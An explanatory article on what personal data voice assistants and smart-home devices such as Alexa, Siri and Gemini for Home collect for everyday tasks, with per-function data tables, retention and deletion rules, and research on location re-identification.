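# What voice assistants and smart-home devices collect to do everyday tasks, and why it matters for privacy

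## How a spoken request is handled and what data it leaves behind

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests and acts on them. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini for Home, which is replacing Google Assistant on Google's speakers and displays. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released the Echo, a voice-controlled home speaker, in 2014. Assistants now also run on televisions, watches, earbuds and glasses. They operate smart-home devices, which are lights, locks, thermostats, cameras and appliances that connect to a network and send data about their activity.

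Voice assistants need personal data to do everyday tasks. A forecast requires a location, a phone call requires a number, and an order requires an address and a means of payment. To judge whether the provider (the company that runs the assistant) respects its users' privacy, we need to know which data each task requires, which data the provider collects in practice, and who else can access the data afterwards.

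### From the wake word to the stored record

An Echo's microphones are already on before someone says "Alexa, play my audiobook." A program on the device compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, the word that triggers the device to start sending audio. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* says that, by default, the device does not store or send sound until it finds a match or someone presses its button.

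When an Echo detects a match for its wake word, it sends a recording that begins a fraction of a second before the word. To do this, it must constantly hold the last moment of sound in temporary memory and overwrite it. Amazon's statement that "no audio is stored" makes sense only if it excludes this buffer.

A blue light shows that audio is streaming to Amazon's servers. A more powerful program there checks for the wake word again, a step Amazon calls "cloud verification". If this check fails, the server stops processing the audio and ends the stream. This cuts short a false activation, a recording that starts when nobody meant to address the assistant (Amazon calls it a "false wake"). It cannot prevent one, because the audio has already left the house when the server checks it. Amazon tells customers that audio from false wakes may appear among their saved recordings.

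If the second check succeeds, software on the server transcribes the recording and works out what the speaker wants. The speaker gave no title, so the server also needs the customer account that Amazon ties to each request. Through Audible, Amazon's audiobook service, that account holds both the book and the point where the listener stopped. The server looks these up, the Echo starts to play, and the audio stream closes once the software determines that the interaction is over.

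Some requests go through a skill, an outside company's service that runs through the assistant, such as a quiz or a restaurant's ordering service. The skill's developer may receive the content of the request, including the transcript, but not the voice recording. If the user doesn't name a skill, Amazon may send the content of the request to several skills and launch the one it thinks can respond best, so the user's words can reach companies that the user never mentioned and that never answered. Amazon doesn't give developers personal information such as a name or email address unless the user allows it.

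After the audiobook starts playing, Amazon keeps the recording, the transcript and Alexa's response. The customer can replay or read them in the Alexa app, where Amazon groups requests that seem related into a single "chat". Amazon may also keep a record of what Alexa did in response, even after the customer deletes the recording and transcript. The company also uses customers' interactions with Alexa to train its machine-learning models, and employees or contractors review a small sample as part of this training. If a customer deletes the data, Amazon may keep using the systems it trained on that data.

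### Four sources of data

When a user says "Play my audiobook," Amazon learns very little from the words. Most of the data needed to carry out the request is already in the user's account. An assistant gets data from four sources, which are worth distinguishing because people are much more aware of some than others.

The most obvious data collected are recordings and transcripts of what the user says, typed requests, and anything else audible in the room while the device is streaming audio.

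The account often already holds much more data. Amazon draws on order history, music listening, notes, calendars, emails and linked outside accounts to answer requests and personalize them. Siri uses similar material. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026, lists data that a device may send, including contacts' names and relationships ("my dad"), the names of installed apps, and the names a household has given to its accessories and to the people who share its home controls.

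Sensors supply data without anyone speaking. Some Echo models use ultrasound, and in some cases wifi signals, to detect whether a person is near. The device does this processing itself and sends Amazon no audio, but it does report that somebody is there. Echo devices with cameras also report events, such as a person facing the screen. Google saves readings of motion, light, temperature, humidity, carbon monoxide and smoke from its home devices. Connected appliances report their device state, meaning what they are doing at a given moment. For example, when somebody adjusts a smart thermostat by hand, Amazon may receive the new setting.

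Inferred data are facts that a company works out from other data. Google lists sleep information, which it derives from sensor readings. Amazon gives the example of a summary showing that a particular light is often on in the evening. Such data can suggest when a household goes to bed, even if nobody has told the company.

People know roughly what they have said to a speaker, and they can look up much of what their account holds. They have no similar occasion to notice when a device records that someone is present or infers their bedtime. Deleting a voice recording does not necessarily remove this other data.

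### Telling one voice from another

In a home with several people, "my audiobook" could refer to anyone's. Amazon resolves this with a voice ID, a stored model of a person's voice that Alexa uses to tell who is speaking. Amazon builds the model from recordings of the user reciting set phrases or talking to Alexa, keeps it on its servers, and updates it over time. When Alexa recognizes a person's voice while they are using a skill, the skill's developer may receive a number that distinguishes that person from others in the home.

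Amazon automatically deletes the voice model if Alexa has not recognized the voice for 18 months. This removes the model of a flatmate who moved out, but the model of someone Alexa recognizes even once a year can remain indefinitely. Amazon applies the same 18-month rule to visual ID, the equivalent for faces on Echo devices with cameras. A voice model deserves more care than a request for a book because people can't replace their voice after a leak the way they can replace a password.

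Apple runs personalized speech recognition on the user's device, not on its servers. The audio that a user records when setting up Siri is end-to-end encrypted when it passes to the user's other Apple devices, so Apple cannot read it on the way. On November 13, 2026, Apple began selling HomeView, a home device with a camera and microphones. *Apple Explains How HomeView Protects Camera and Microphone Data* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Apple protects the device's face and voice recognition with what it calls Secure Exclaves, parts of the system isolated from the rest.

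### What changed with large language models

Older assistants mostly handled single commands. Newer ones use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and can hold a conversation. Amazon began rolling out Alexa+ in March 2025, Google has Gemini for Home, and Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June 2026. Conversation is more convenient when users don't have to repeat a wake word and the assistant can read documents and draw on what was said earlier, but each of these features expands what the provider collects.

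Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains that joining Alexa+ switches on Follow Up Mode on compatible Echo devices and in the Alexa app, which lets the user speak again after an answer without saying "Alexa". On some Echo Show models, which have screens, the user can also interrupt without the wake word when the camera detects a person facing the device. Follow Up Mode stays on after someone leaves Alexa+ until they turn it off. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa can mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up. A light still shows when the Echo is recording, but for a while after each answer, a recording can start without anyone deliberately triggering it.

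Google's *Bring home the magic of Gemini* also invites customers to "chat freely, interrupt, and ask follow-up questions". Droid Life, a technology news site, calls Google's follow-up feature Continued Conversation. Android Authority, another technology news site, reported a 2026 update that reduced accidental activations, filtered background speech better and ended conversations sooner after the user says "Stop" or "No thanks". Google probably made these fixes because the faults were noticeable, though the reports don't indicate how frequent they were or how many remain.

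Alexa+ also lets users share images, files and emails. Amazon extracts text and image descriptions from these attachments, stores them with the originals, and may use them to answer later questions. In Amazon's example, Alexa+ brings up a meatball recipe the user once shared when the user asks about Italian cuisine. Amazon may keep the extracted text or a summary of it even if the user deletes the attachment.

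A user can ask Alexa+ to remember a detail, and Amazon warns that anyone using the household's devices may be able to retrieve it. Alexa can also retain details that nobody asked it to keep. For example, it can use a preference for Thai food mentioned in one conversation to suggest a restaurant in another.

With Alexa+, Amazon may also send a skill's developer relevant information from a user's earlier interactions along with the current request. Amazon gives the example of a user who asks a music skill for a vacation playlist. The music company also receives the user's earlier conversations about snorkeling gear and beach destinations, which someone thinking only about the words spoken to the skill would not expect.

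Siri AI can use more of the user's existing material. It can search messages, emails and photos, for example to find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, and answer questions about whatever is on the screen. Apple says that the index for these searches works entirely on the device. A new Siri app shows past conversations, which Apple syncs between the user's devices with end-to-end encryption. The assistant's wider access to data on the phone does not necessarily mean that Apple stores more data itself.

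### The end of Alexa's local option

Amazon said it withdrew the privacy setting "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" because of these models' computing needs. The setting had let an Echo carry out commands without first sending the audio to Amazon. WashU, the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, reports that only three earlier versions of the Echo offered it. On March 14, 2025, Amazon emailed customers that the option would end on March 28. The email apparently went only to people who had the setting switched on, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*.

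Amazon wrote in an email that it was adding generative features "that rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". Four days later, it told Popular Science that it was focusing on the privacy controls that customers use most and that work well with such features. Customers could still choose not to have their recordings saved. With that choice, the audio still goes to Amazon, which deletes it after processing the request but keeps the transcript for a further 30 days. Choosing not to save recordings also disables voice ID and the personalized handling of music, shopping and reminders that depends on it.

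Nothing changed for most Echo owners that March, because their recordings were already going to Amazon's servers. Amazon said that only a very small minority of its English-language customers had used the setting that prevented this. The great majority of Echo models never offered that setting, so its low use is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems.

Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University, told WashU that smart speakers and phones lack the processing power to run large AI models. That explains why Alexa+ needs servers, but it explains much less well why customers who wanted only the original Alexa had to lose a function their devices already performed. Iqbal's own complaint was about transparency and control, and he pointed to Apple as a company that sends data to its servers more selectively.

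### What each assistant now processes locally

Local processing means handling a request on the device or inside the home, without sending it to the provider's servers. Independent evidence on how current assistants do this is thin. De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, audited a Google Home Mini, an Echo Dot and Siri on a MacBook in September and October 2025. Siri scored highest for compliance with Canadian privacy principles and Google for usability, while Alexa was weaker on transparency about how long Amazon keeps data. However, the researchers scored only settings screens and published policies, and chose not to verify the products' technical safeguards. Information about where processing happens therefore comes mostly from the companies themselves.

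According to Amazon, an Echo processes little on the device itself. It detects the wake word, and it can recognize hand gestures in front of a camera and selected sounds, such as coughing or snoring, without sending the video or audio to Amazon. Ordinary spoken requests go to Amazon's servers. The exception is Local Voice Control, which lets some Echo devices carry out a limited set of commands, such as switching a supported light or plug, while the internet connection is down. When the connection returns, the Echo uploads the recordings of those requests. A setting labeled "local" may therefore still allow recordings to leave the device.

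Google's documents are less specific. Its help page *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant* refers readers to the company's general privacy policy for what Google collects during a conversation. Google's 2026 information sheet for the Google Home Speaker and Gemini lists wifi and an internet connection as requirements for its subscription features. This is consistent with Google processing speech on its servers but does not prove it, since a speaker could turn speech into text itself and still need a connection to fetch the answer.

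Where a Siri request is processed depends on whether Siri AI is switched on. Without it, Apple says, the device processes requests itself "whenever possible". With it, a request may instead go to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple says handles the request without storing the data or making them accessible to Apple. The server also helps determine whether the device could fulfill the request, so Siri AI may send a request to a server even when the phone ends up doing the task on its own.

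Apple still keeps some data by default. It stores search requests, including those made through Siri, unless the user turns off the Help Apple Improve Search setting. It also stores the category of each request, whether it succeeded and, if the user has turned on location for Siri, the device's approximate location. Apple may keep this usage data for up to two years under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not linked to the user's account. It stores audio only if the user opts in. Amazon, by contrast, stores recordings under the customer's account, partly so that the customer can play back what their Echo sent.

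Apple invites outside experts to verify its promises about Private Cloud Compute, which offers more assurance than a privacy policy alone. However, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Apple's security researchers as writing that the most demanding tasks run on Google Cloud, under protections that Apple designed to match its own. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out in June 2026 that, until Apple opens the Google Cloud part to the same inspection, users largely have to take the company's word that it is secure.

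Siri and Alexa also differ less when both run on smart speakers. Apple warns that using Siri on a HomePod, its smart speaker, may require additional server processing of audio and transcripts. MacRumors' *Siri AI Still Not Enabled on HomePod Mini 2* (2026) explains that Siri AI needs at least 8 gigabytes of memory and the HomePod mini 2 has only 2, so requests that involve personal data such as messages will need a paired iPhone or iPad. Pandey (2026), in *HomePod mini 2's biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta*, reported on December 1 that owners could try Siri AI in a test version, with general release expected this month. The original HomePod mini will not get Siri AI, according to Christoffel (2026) in *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini*. Much of Apple's advantage in local processing depends on the phone, so a household that buys only the speaker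 gets less of it.

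## Listing the data each function uses

In one day, a household with an Echo in the kitchen and a connected lamp in the living room might use Alexa to check tomorrow's weather, call a grandmother, order batteries, get advice on sleeping better, and turn off the lamp.

Each request calls on a different function of the assistant, and each function uses several types of data. To judge whether Amazon collects more than it needs, the household first needs a list of the data each function uses. Companies tend to organize their explanations differently. Google's privacy page for home devices, for example, groups data mostly by origin, such as details entered during setup, sensor readings, audio and video, and technical data. Someone who wants to know what data a single weather forecast uses has to search every group.

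### Building the map

The household can make its own map, with one row per function listing the data types it uses. Each combination of a function and a data type, such as "weather, location", is a function-data pair. For each pair, the household notes where the data come from, whether the function requires them, where they go, and how long the provider keeps them.

Organizations can map their own processing in much the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a Privacy Framework, a voluntary tool for managing privacy risk (NIST, 2025). The NIST (2020) version includes a map of what a system does with each piece of data, who operates its components, and how third parties interact with it. *NIST Privacy Framework* (Lefkovitz, 2020) also lists the purpose of each use and the categories of people whose data an organization processes. People at home can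 easily overlook that last item, as when the call to the grandmother uses her phone number even though she may never have used Alexa.

The "required" column needs a strict definition, because almost any data could make an assistant slightly better. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, distinguishes four common purposes for processing data in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021): carrying out requests, improving the software, identifying people by voice, and building profiles for personalized content or advertising. Under EU law, a provider needs consent to store or read data on a user's device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. Data therefore count as "required" in the map only if the assistant could not carry out the request without them. For example, a local forecast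 requires a location but not a record of last month's forecasts, even if Amazon could use that record to improve Alexa.

Account information is harder to classify. The EDPB noted in 2021 that every voice assistant needed at least one registered user, and told providers to consider whether each function needs one. An assistant could give the forecast for a named town without an account. The map should therefore separate the data a task requires from the data the provider has chosen to require.

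In the "where it goes" column, the main options are the device, the home network, the provider, and a third party. Apple (2025) says, for instance, that when Siri reads messages aloud, their contents aren't sent to its servers because the request doesn't require it. When a request uses a skill, the skill's developer typically receives what the EDPB calls "intentions" and "slots", meaning what the user wants and the details of the request. The slot would be "Austin" in a request for that city's forecast, but it could be a symptom in a request to a health skill, so a developer can receive sensitive data without receiving the recording.

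How long the provider keeps data often depends on a setting. According to *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, Google saves voice queries for 18 months by default when Home History and its voice recognition feature are on. Users can change this to 3 or 36 months, or turn off automatic deletion. De Clark and colleagues found Alexa less transparent about retention, so Alexa users may find this column the hardest to complete.

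The weather request shows what a row looks like in practice. The entries below come from Amazon's FAQs.

| Data type | Source | Required for the forecast? | Where it goes | How long Amazon keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | ZIP code that Amazon holds, or the phone's location in the Alexa app | Yes, but an approximate one is enough | Amazon; a weather skill may receive the ZIP code | The FAQs give no period; the user can delete phone location data |
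| Voice recording | The Echo's microphones | Yes on an Echo, which relies on Amazon's servers to transcribe it | Amazon, but not skill developers | Until the user deletes it, for 3 or 18 months, or only during processing, depending on the setting |
| Transcript | Amazon's software, from the recording | Yes, while Alexa handles the request | Amazon; a skill's developer may receive it | As for the recording, but 30 days if the user chooses not to save recordings |

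### An inventory of 64 functions

The household doesn't have to think of every function and data type itself, because Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory of what voice assistants do in the home and which data each function uses in *Privacy across the boundary*. They drew on earlier academic studies and on public material about Alexa and Google Assistant, including Wikipedia's article on Alexa. Two of the researchers assigned data types to each function and settled disagreements by discussion.

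The inventory contains 64 functions, 34 data types and 183 function-data pairs. The researchers sorted the functions into seven groups and later filtered them for a survey. The table gives the size of each group, with pairs counted from the researchers' published lists.

| Group | Examples | Functions | Pairs | Functions after filtering | Pairs after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal basics | Alarms, reminders | 7 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
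| Multimedia entertainment | Music, voice games | 7 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Device control | Lights, locks | 22 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Health | Health advice, nutrition planning | 6 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Contact | Calls, messages | 5 | 20 | 3 | 11 |
| Consumption | Shopping, taxis | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Search | Weather, news | 15 | 40 | 12 | 38 |
| Total | | 64 | 183 | 22 | 74 |

The number of functions in a group mostly depends on how finely the researchers divided it. A rice cooker and a humidifier are separate functions, while all shopping counts as one. The two consumption functions may still matter more to a household's privacy than several of the appliances.

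Preference is the most common data type in Zhang and colleagues' list, followed by history, which 20 functions use. However, they report that location and account data come second, with 15 functions each. They also report that 35 functions use preference, but that count includes the "plant preference" of an automatic watering system, which they count again as a separate type to reach their total of 34 types. These small errors don't change the broader pattern. Records of what people like and have done before appear under far more functions than data specific to one task, such as payment information, which appears under only two.

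The paper describes preference as "required" by 35 functions, but that doesn't mean all of them need this information. In the questionnaire based on the inventory, participants read that a function "may collect" a given type of data. The second wording is more plausible, since a rice cooker can cook rice without knowing anyone's tastes. The inventory is a good guide to what a function might use, but the household has to decide which data it needs.

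The inventory is also based on documents and the coders' judgment. The researchers did not measure what devices send, which can differ from what companies describe. Some of their judgments are odd. For home surveillance, the inventory lists daily activity, daily routine and preference but not video, although Google stores footage from its cameras for customers who choose video storage. It lists no data for translation, although the assistant must receive the words it translates. It lists voice under only four functions, although people can make almost any of these requests by speaking.

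Other entries, such as the weather, the condition of plants and outdoor temperature, aren't personal data in any ordinary sense. Readings from inside a home deserve more caution, because a company can use some of them to work out whether anyone is there. Google's Nest thermostats, for instance, use their sensors to detect people in a room and adjust the heating. A household using the inventory should ask where each reading comes from before crossing it off.

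### What the filter leaves out

Zhang and colleagues wanted to survey how people perceive the risk of data leaving their home or reaching other companies, so they kept only functions that need a provider or third party. They excluded functions that mainly control local devices or run as built-in features. They also merged some similar functions, such as music with radio, and ordinary messages with those on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app.

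The paper reports that 23 functions and 72 pairs remained after filtering, covering 21 data types. The filtered list in its appendix also has 21 data types, but 22 functions and 74 pairs. The missing function is probably email, which appears in the full inventory and the survey results. Adding email would give 23 functions but 78 pairs, so the omission doesn't explain the reported total of 72 pairs.

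Removing device control has a larger effect on the household's map, taking out 22 functions and 63 pairs, more than a third of the inventory. The researchers reasoned that these functions don't require an outside provider. That can be true of a lamp with a local controller, but it is usually wrong for a lamp connected to Alexa. Amazon normally receives the spoken command and may receive the lamp's state, and according to Amazon's FAQs, the lamp's manufacturer may keep separate information.

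The filter also removes some functions from the groups it keeps. It drops sleep monitoring from the health group, although Google's second-generation Nest Hub, a smart display, can send Google a record of coughing and snoring. The device analyzes the sounds itself and sends only the events. The filter may have made the survey manageable, but a household that wants to trace its data should start with the full inventory.

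### What ten assistants declare

The inventory describes functions in general, but a particular company may handle the data differently. In September 2024, Zhang and colleagues reviewed public information about smart speakers from 14 manufacturers, using both official documents and unofficial websites. Several of the speakers ran Alexa, so the review covered 10 assistants. For each assistant, the researchers recorded whether all, part or none of its data went over the internet and to third parties, or whether this was unclear.

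Six of the 10 assistants sent at least part of their data over the internet, according to this review. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other four did. They classified five assistants as sharing all the data they collected with third parties, three as sharing part of it, one as unclear, and only Siri as sharing none. Half didn't specify whether they encrypted data, and half didn't explain whether they anonymized it.

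The declarations were more uniform about common types of data. Nine assistants' declarations listed a broad range of collected data, including location, device usage and voice recordings. Only two listed gift card details, and two listed users' comments or posts.

Classifying Alexa as sharing "all" its data is hard to reconcile with Amazon's FAQs, according to which skill developers don't receive voice recordings. When a customer buys something through a skill with a payment method stored at Amazon, the developer may receive its last four digits but not the full details. Amazon may have changed its rules since 2024, but "part" describes the current ones better. "Part" is still a broad category that could cover both a company that shares a ZIP code with a weather service and one that shares nearly everything.

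The 2024 review is also out of date, since it predates both Alexa+ and Siri AI. It is better evidence of how unclear companies' disclosures were than of what any one assistant does today. The audit by De Clark and colleagues is a year newer but doesn't list the data each function uses.

### The household's starting list

The full inventory below lists the data types for the household's five requests. The second column contains the types that appear in more than one request.

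| Request | Types shared with another request | Types found only in this request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Location | Schedule, temperature, weather | 4 |
| Call | Account information, history | Contact, content, voice | 5 |
| Order | Account information, location, preference | Payment information | 4 |
| Health advice | Account information, daily routine, preference | Health information | 4 |
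| Light | Daily routine, history, location, preference | Device information, device layout, home layout, lightness | 8 |

This makes 25 pairs but only 17 distinct types of data. Location, account information and preference each appear in three requests, while history and daily routine each appear in two. The other 12 types appear once each.

The request to turn off a lamp has the longest list of data, although it seems the least personal of the five. To follow the command, Alexa needs to know which lamp the speaker means and how to operate it. Most of the other data are useful only if the system also anticipates what people want. Alexa's Hunches feature, for example, uses the state of connected devices and signals such as the user's location to suggest actions, and can turn off lights when people are away. Amazon turns on Hunches by default, so a household that only wants to switch a lamp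 by voice may also be using a function that predicts its behavior.

Types of data that recur deserve attention because a single source can serve several functions. But the same label can cover quite different information. For the forecast, "location" might mean a ZIP code; for the delivery, a street address; and for the lamp, whether someone's phone has left home. "History" could be a list of calls or a record of when the living room was lit. A household that approved "location" once for every function could approve the use of its exact address for a weather forecast, so it should judge each function's use of each type of data separately.

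The starting list also needs corrections. Outdoor temperature and weather conditions come from a weather service and reveal nothing about the household, so those two pairs should be removed. Voice belongs in all five rows because the household speaks every request, which adds four pairs. Amazon also links each request to the customer's account, so account information should be added to the weather and light rows, the only two without it. The corrected list has 29 pairs and 15 types.

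Schedule data is harder to list because the same function can require different data depending on how a person phrases the request. Checking whether it will rain tomorrow doesn't require a calendar, but if someone asks whether they will need an umbrella on the way to their dentist appointment, Alexa needs the appointment time.

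## Weather, directions, questions and music: location and history

The household's Echo stays in the kitchen, so it can fetch a local forecast without tracking anyone, using an address that somebody typed into the Alexa app. Amazon's *Change Your Alexa Device Location* tells customers to enter their "complete address", which Amazon uses for "weather, time, and other features". Google's speakers also use the home address by default for weather, time and nearby places, unless the user names somewhere else.

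### Where an assistant gets a location

The Alexa app can also collect a phone's location, but only if the user grants permission. Amazon uses it for weather, traffic and restaurant recommendations, and for reminders tied to a place. On some phones, the app also needs this permission to find nearby Bluetooth devices and wifi networks during set-up. Someone who taps "allow" to set up a new speaker may not realize they have also agreed to those other uses.

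A company can also estimate a location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Apple may match it to a geographic region to make Siri's answers more relevant. The estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on the phone's location permission. Nearby wifi access points can give a much more precise location because each one has a short range and rarely moves. Google lists them as a source of location data, along with GPS and places that users label as home or work.

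An assistant can use those labeled places instead of a live position. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers Gemini on phones, on the web and in cars, but not on home speakers. By default, Gemini answers "What's the weather?" using the general area of the IP address or the home or work address saved in the user's Google Account. With permission, it also uses the device's precise location, but it may receive a precise location from another Google service, such as Maps, even if the user has turned off precise location in the Google app. Users can't opt out of sharing their general area, since Google always collects some location data when they use Gemini.

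### How much precision each function needs

A postcode is enough for a weather forecast. According to Amazon's *Enhance Your Skill With Address Information*, skill developers can request either a customer's full address or only the country and postal code, and may request an address only when the skill requires it. The weather company AccuWeather was an early user of this tool, according to Fortune (2017). If a customer in North America hasn't entered an address, the skill may receive the default postcode 98109, which is that of Amazon's Seattle headquarters, and a weather skill could then give a forecast for the wrong city.

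Some questions need a more precise location than others. According to Apple (2019), Siri uses a general location to answer a sports question and a more specific one to find the nearest grocery store. Directions need a starting point accurate to the street, a destination, and usually location updates along the way. The destination can be more sensitive than the starting point, for instance if it is a clinic or a divorce lawyer's office. Apple associates the data a device sends to Maps with random identifiers instead of the user's identity.

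A location-based reminder, such as "remind me to buy batteries when I get to the supermarket", is more demanding still, because the phone must keep checking its position until the user arrives. On certain phones, the Alexa app needs permission to run in the background at all times for this. In principle, a phone could compare its position with the supermarket's by itself and send nothing until it gets there.

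Companies sometimes collect a more precise location than a question requires. In *AppleStorm*, Magid (2025) intercepted Siri's traffic on a Mac. Magid did the work for Lumia, a company that sells tools for monitoring such data flows. Asking Siri for the time produced no network traffic, but asking "What is the weather today?" sent Apple the coordinates of the cafe where Magid was working. The same message listed the weather apps on the computer, including one in a Windows virtual machine.

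Apple discloses that it receives the device's location with each request if the user has turned on Location Services for Siri. Magid's test shows that this location can be more precise than a postcode even when a postcode would be enough. This was one researcher's test on one Mac, and it predates Siri AI, so it isn't evidence of what an iPhone sends today.

### Why repeated locations identify people

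Very few people share the same sequence of places and times, even though thousands may share a postcode. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues measured this with 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location only to the nearest antenna and the nearest hour. The researchers picked random points, each a place and a time, from a person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same ones. Four points singled out 95% of people, and two singled out more than half.

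Blurring the location data reduced uniqueness only slowly. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so it was still about four-fifths as high when the data was ten times coarser.

The risk of re-identification falls only slowly as a location dataset grows, according to Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye's *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021). Using a model, they estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The lower bound they could prove was 22%, which is far less alarming but still a lot of people.

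To put a name to a record that has been singled out, someone must already know where that person was on a few occasions. A colleague, an ex-partner or a company with another dataset may well know this.

This hardly matters for the kitchen Echo. A thousand weather requests from the same counter all give the same location, though they also show when somebody was at home. A phone produces the kind of trace the researchers studied, and Google and Apple protect it differently.

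Instead of a device's precise location, Google stores a larger area in a user's Gemini activity. The area covers more than 3 square kilometers and has at least 1,000 users, so that it doesn't identify the person. This is a sensible safeguard for one prompt, but the 2013 results suggest it would be much weaker for a long series of prompts that someone could link. Apple's changing identifiers for Siri requests should limit such linking by breaking the record of a day's movements into short pieces.

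### What questions, news and music add

A voice assistant can play jazz without any personal history, but it needs some to play "something I'd like" or resume a podcast. For such requests, Amazon draws on the customer's account and past conversations. Alexa+ can sound excited or sympathetic depending on whether the customer's favorite team won, which requires Amazon to have some record of that team. If an Echo has a camera and visual ID is switched on, Alexa can recognize a person's face and deliver news stories relevant to them.

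Google's Gemini app has a similar feature called Memory, which uses past chats to generate "personalized insights". Google warns that these insights may draw on sensitive information from the chats. Users can keep a conversation from being used this way by deleting it or holding it in a temporary chat. Google can also use the text of Google Assistant requests made on its home devices to help choose the ads it shows.

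Siri keeps a history on the device for personalization. In the February 2026 version of its Siri notice, Apple also listed the music and podcasts a user enjoys among the details a device may send with a request. Apple said it doesn't use such data to build marketing profiles.

These records can reveal more together than each does alone. Suppose someone in the household asks Alexa for next week's weather in Lisbon, and the next day asks how long it takes to drive to the airport at five in the morning. Neither question is obviously private, but combined with the address in the Echo's settings, they suggest a trip, its approximate date and a house that may be empty. The plan can also reach a company that had no part in the original question, just as Amazon may pass the snorkeling conversation to a music skill.

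Repeated requests can also suggest what people believe and who they live with. Someone who asks every Friday when the sun sets may be preparing for the Jewish Sabbath, and someone who asks every evening during Ramadan may be waiting to break a fast. A daily request for a partisan news podcast hints at how a person votes. A lullaby playlist that starts at seven each night suggests there is a small child in the home.

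All of these guesses could be wrong. The person asking about sunset may be a photographer, and the trip to Lisbon may be a grandmother's. But even a wrong guess about religion or politics can harm someone, who may never learn that anyone made it. In a shared home, anyone who can open the household's Alexa history, not just a company, can read the questions and make these guesses.

### Deleting location from Alexa

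A customer who wants Amazon to forget where they have been can start with the phone's settings, which stop the Alexa app from collecting its position. To remove what Amazon already has, they must submit a deletion request for each device on which they have installed the app. Amazon's *Learn How We Use Alexa Geolocation Data And How To Delete It* lists five kinds of data that this request leaves in place:

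| What remains | What the customer can do |
|---|---|
| Locations used by Find My, which helps people find lost devices | Delete them separately, under a device that uses Find My |
| Routines and reminders tied to a place | Delete them on their own pages |
| Alexa's answers that depended on location | Manage them in the voice history |
| Data held by skills and other outside services | Manage the permissions given to each skill |
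| Data that Emergency Assist shared with responders or emergency contacts | Cancel the subscription |

Removing a location takes several steps because each function keeps its own copy. A reminder to buy batteries contains the supermarket, and a reply about the weather contains the town. The steps in the last two rows of the table don't guarantee deletion. Withdrawing a permission stops a skill from receiving more data, but Amazon warns that deleting data on its side may not remove what a developer has already collected. An emergency contact may still remember the address after the customer cancels Emergency Assist. The customer also has to change the Echo's address, which is a separate device setting.

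For several years, Amazon may have kept some Alexa app users' locations after they asked for them to be deleted. In 2023 the US government sued Amazon on a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), on many occasions between January 2018 and early 2022 Amazon kept users' locations in secondary storage that deletion requests didn't reach. Employees regularly used the data there to improve Alexa. Amazon allegedly discovered the problem in February 2018, marked it as corrected that October, learned in April 2019 that it wasn't, and acted in September 2019. It then found further deletion errors five times, the last in early 2022.

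Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and Schuster (2023) reported in July that the court had entered the order. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon must delete app location data when a customer asks and may not use the deleted data to build or improve products. It may keep using products it built with the data before the deletion. Amazon must also run a privacy program for this data for 20 years. When it asks for access to a phone's location, it must link to an explanation of why it collects the data and how to delete it.

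The order covers coordinates from a phone's GPS chip, so its location rules don't apply to the address typed in for the Echo. It exempts a record only if Amazon can't reasonably link it to other personal information and the coordinates have fewer than three decimal places. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometers, so three decimal places locate a phone to within roughly a city block, and two to within about a kilometer. Removing the name from a precise trace is therefore not enough to exempt it. A nameless trace with two decimal places would be exempt, although the research on phone records suggests that a long one could still single out one person.

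### How Google and Apple compare

Deleting data is simpler for a Google speaker than for the phone app, which has more exceptions. In Home History, a user can delete a single request, the last hour or day, a chosen period or everything. If a human reviewer has seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years along with related data, which can include location, and the user can't delete it. Google disconnects these chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. The protection this gives depends partly on whether anyone could link one person's chats to each other. Even with Keep Activity off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours, and it may still save locations through other settings, such as Location History.

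Apple's notice describes fewer places to check. A user can set Siri's location access to "Never", separately turn off location for Siri's suggestions, and delete the request history stored on the device. Because Apple doesn't tie the data on its servers to an account, anyone searching under the user's name can find less, but the user can't easily inspect that data either.

### The household's weather row

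The household's corrected list has four types of data for tomorrow's forecast.

| Data type | What the forecast requires | What Amazon may hold | How the household can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A town or postcode | The Echo's full address, and a phone's position if the app has permission | Turn off the phone permission, request deletion for each phone, and review the Echo's address |
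| Voice | The spoken request, until Alexa answers | The recording, the transcript and Alexa's reply | Delete them, or set automatic deletion |
| Account information | None, if the speaker names the town | The account to which Amazon ties the request | No option while the household uses the Echo |
| Schedule | None for "tomorrow" | Calendar entries, if someone has linked a calendar | Unlink the calendar |

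The household could also name its town when asking for the weather. Alexa then wouldn't need the stored address for the forecast, but Amazon would still have it for other features.

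## Calls, messages and email: contacts and communications

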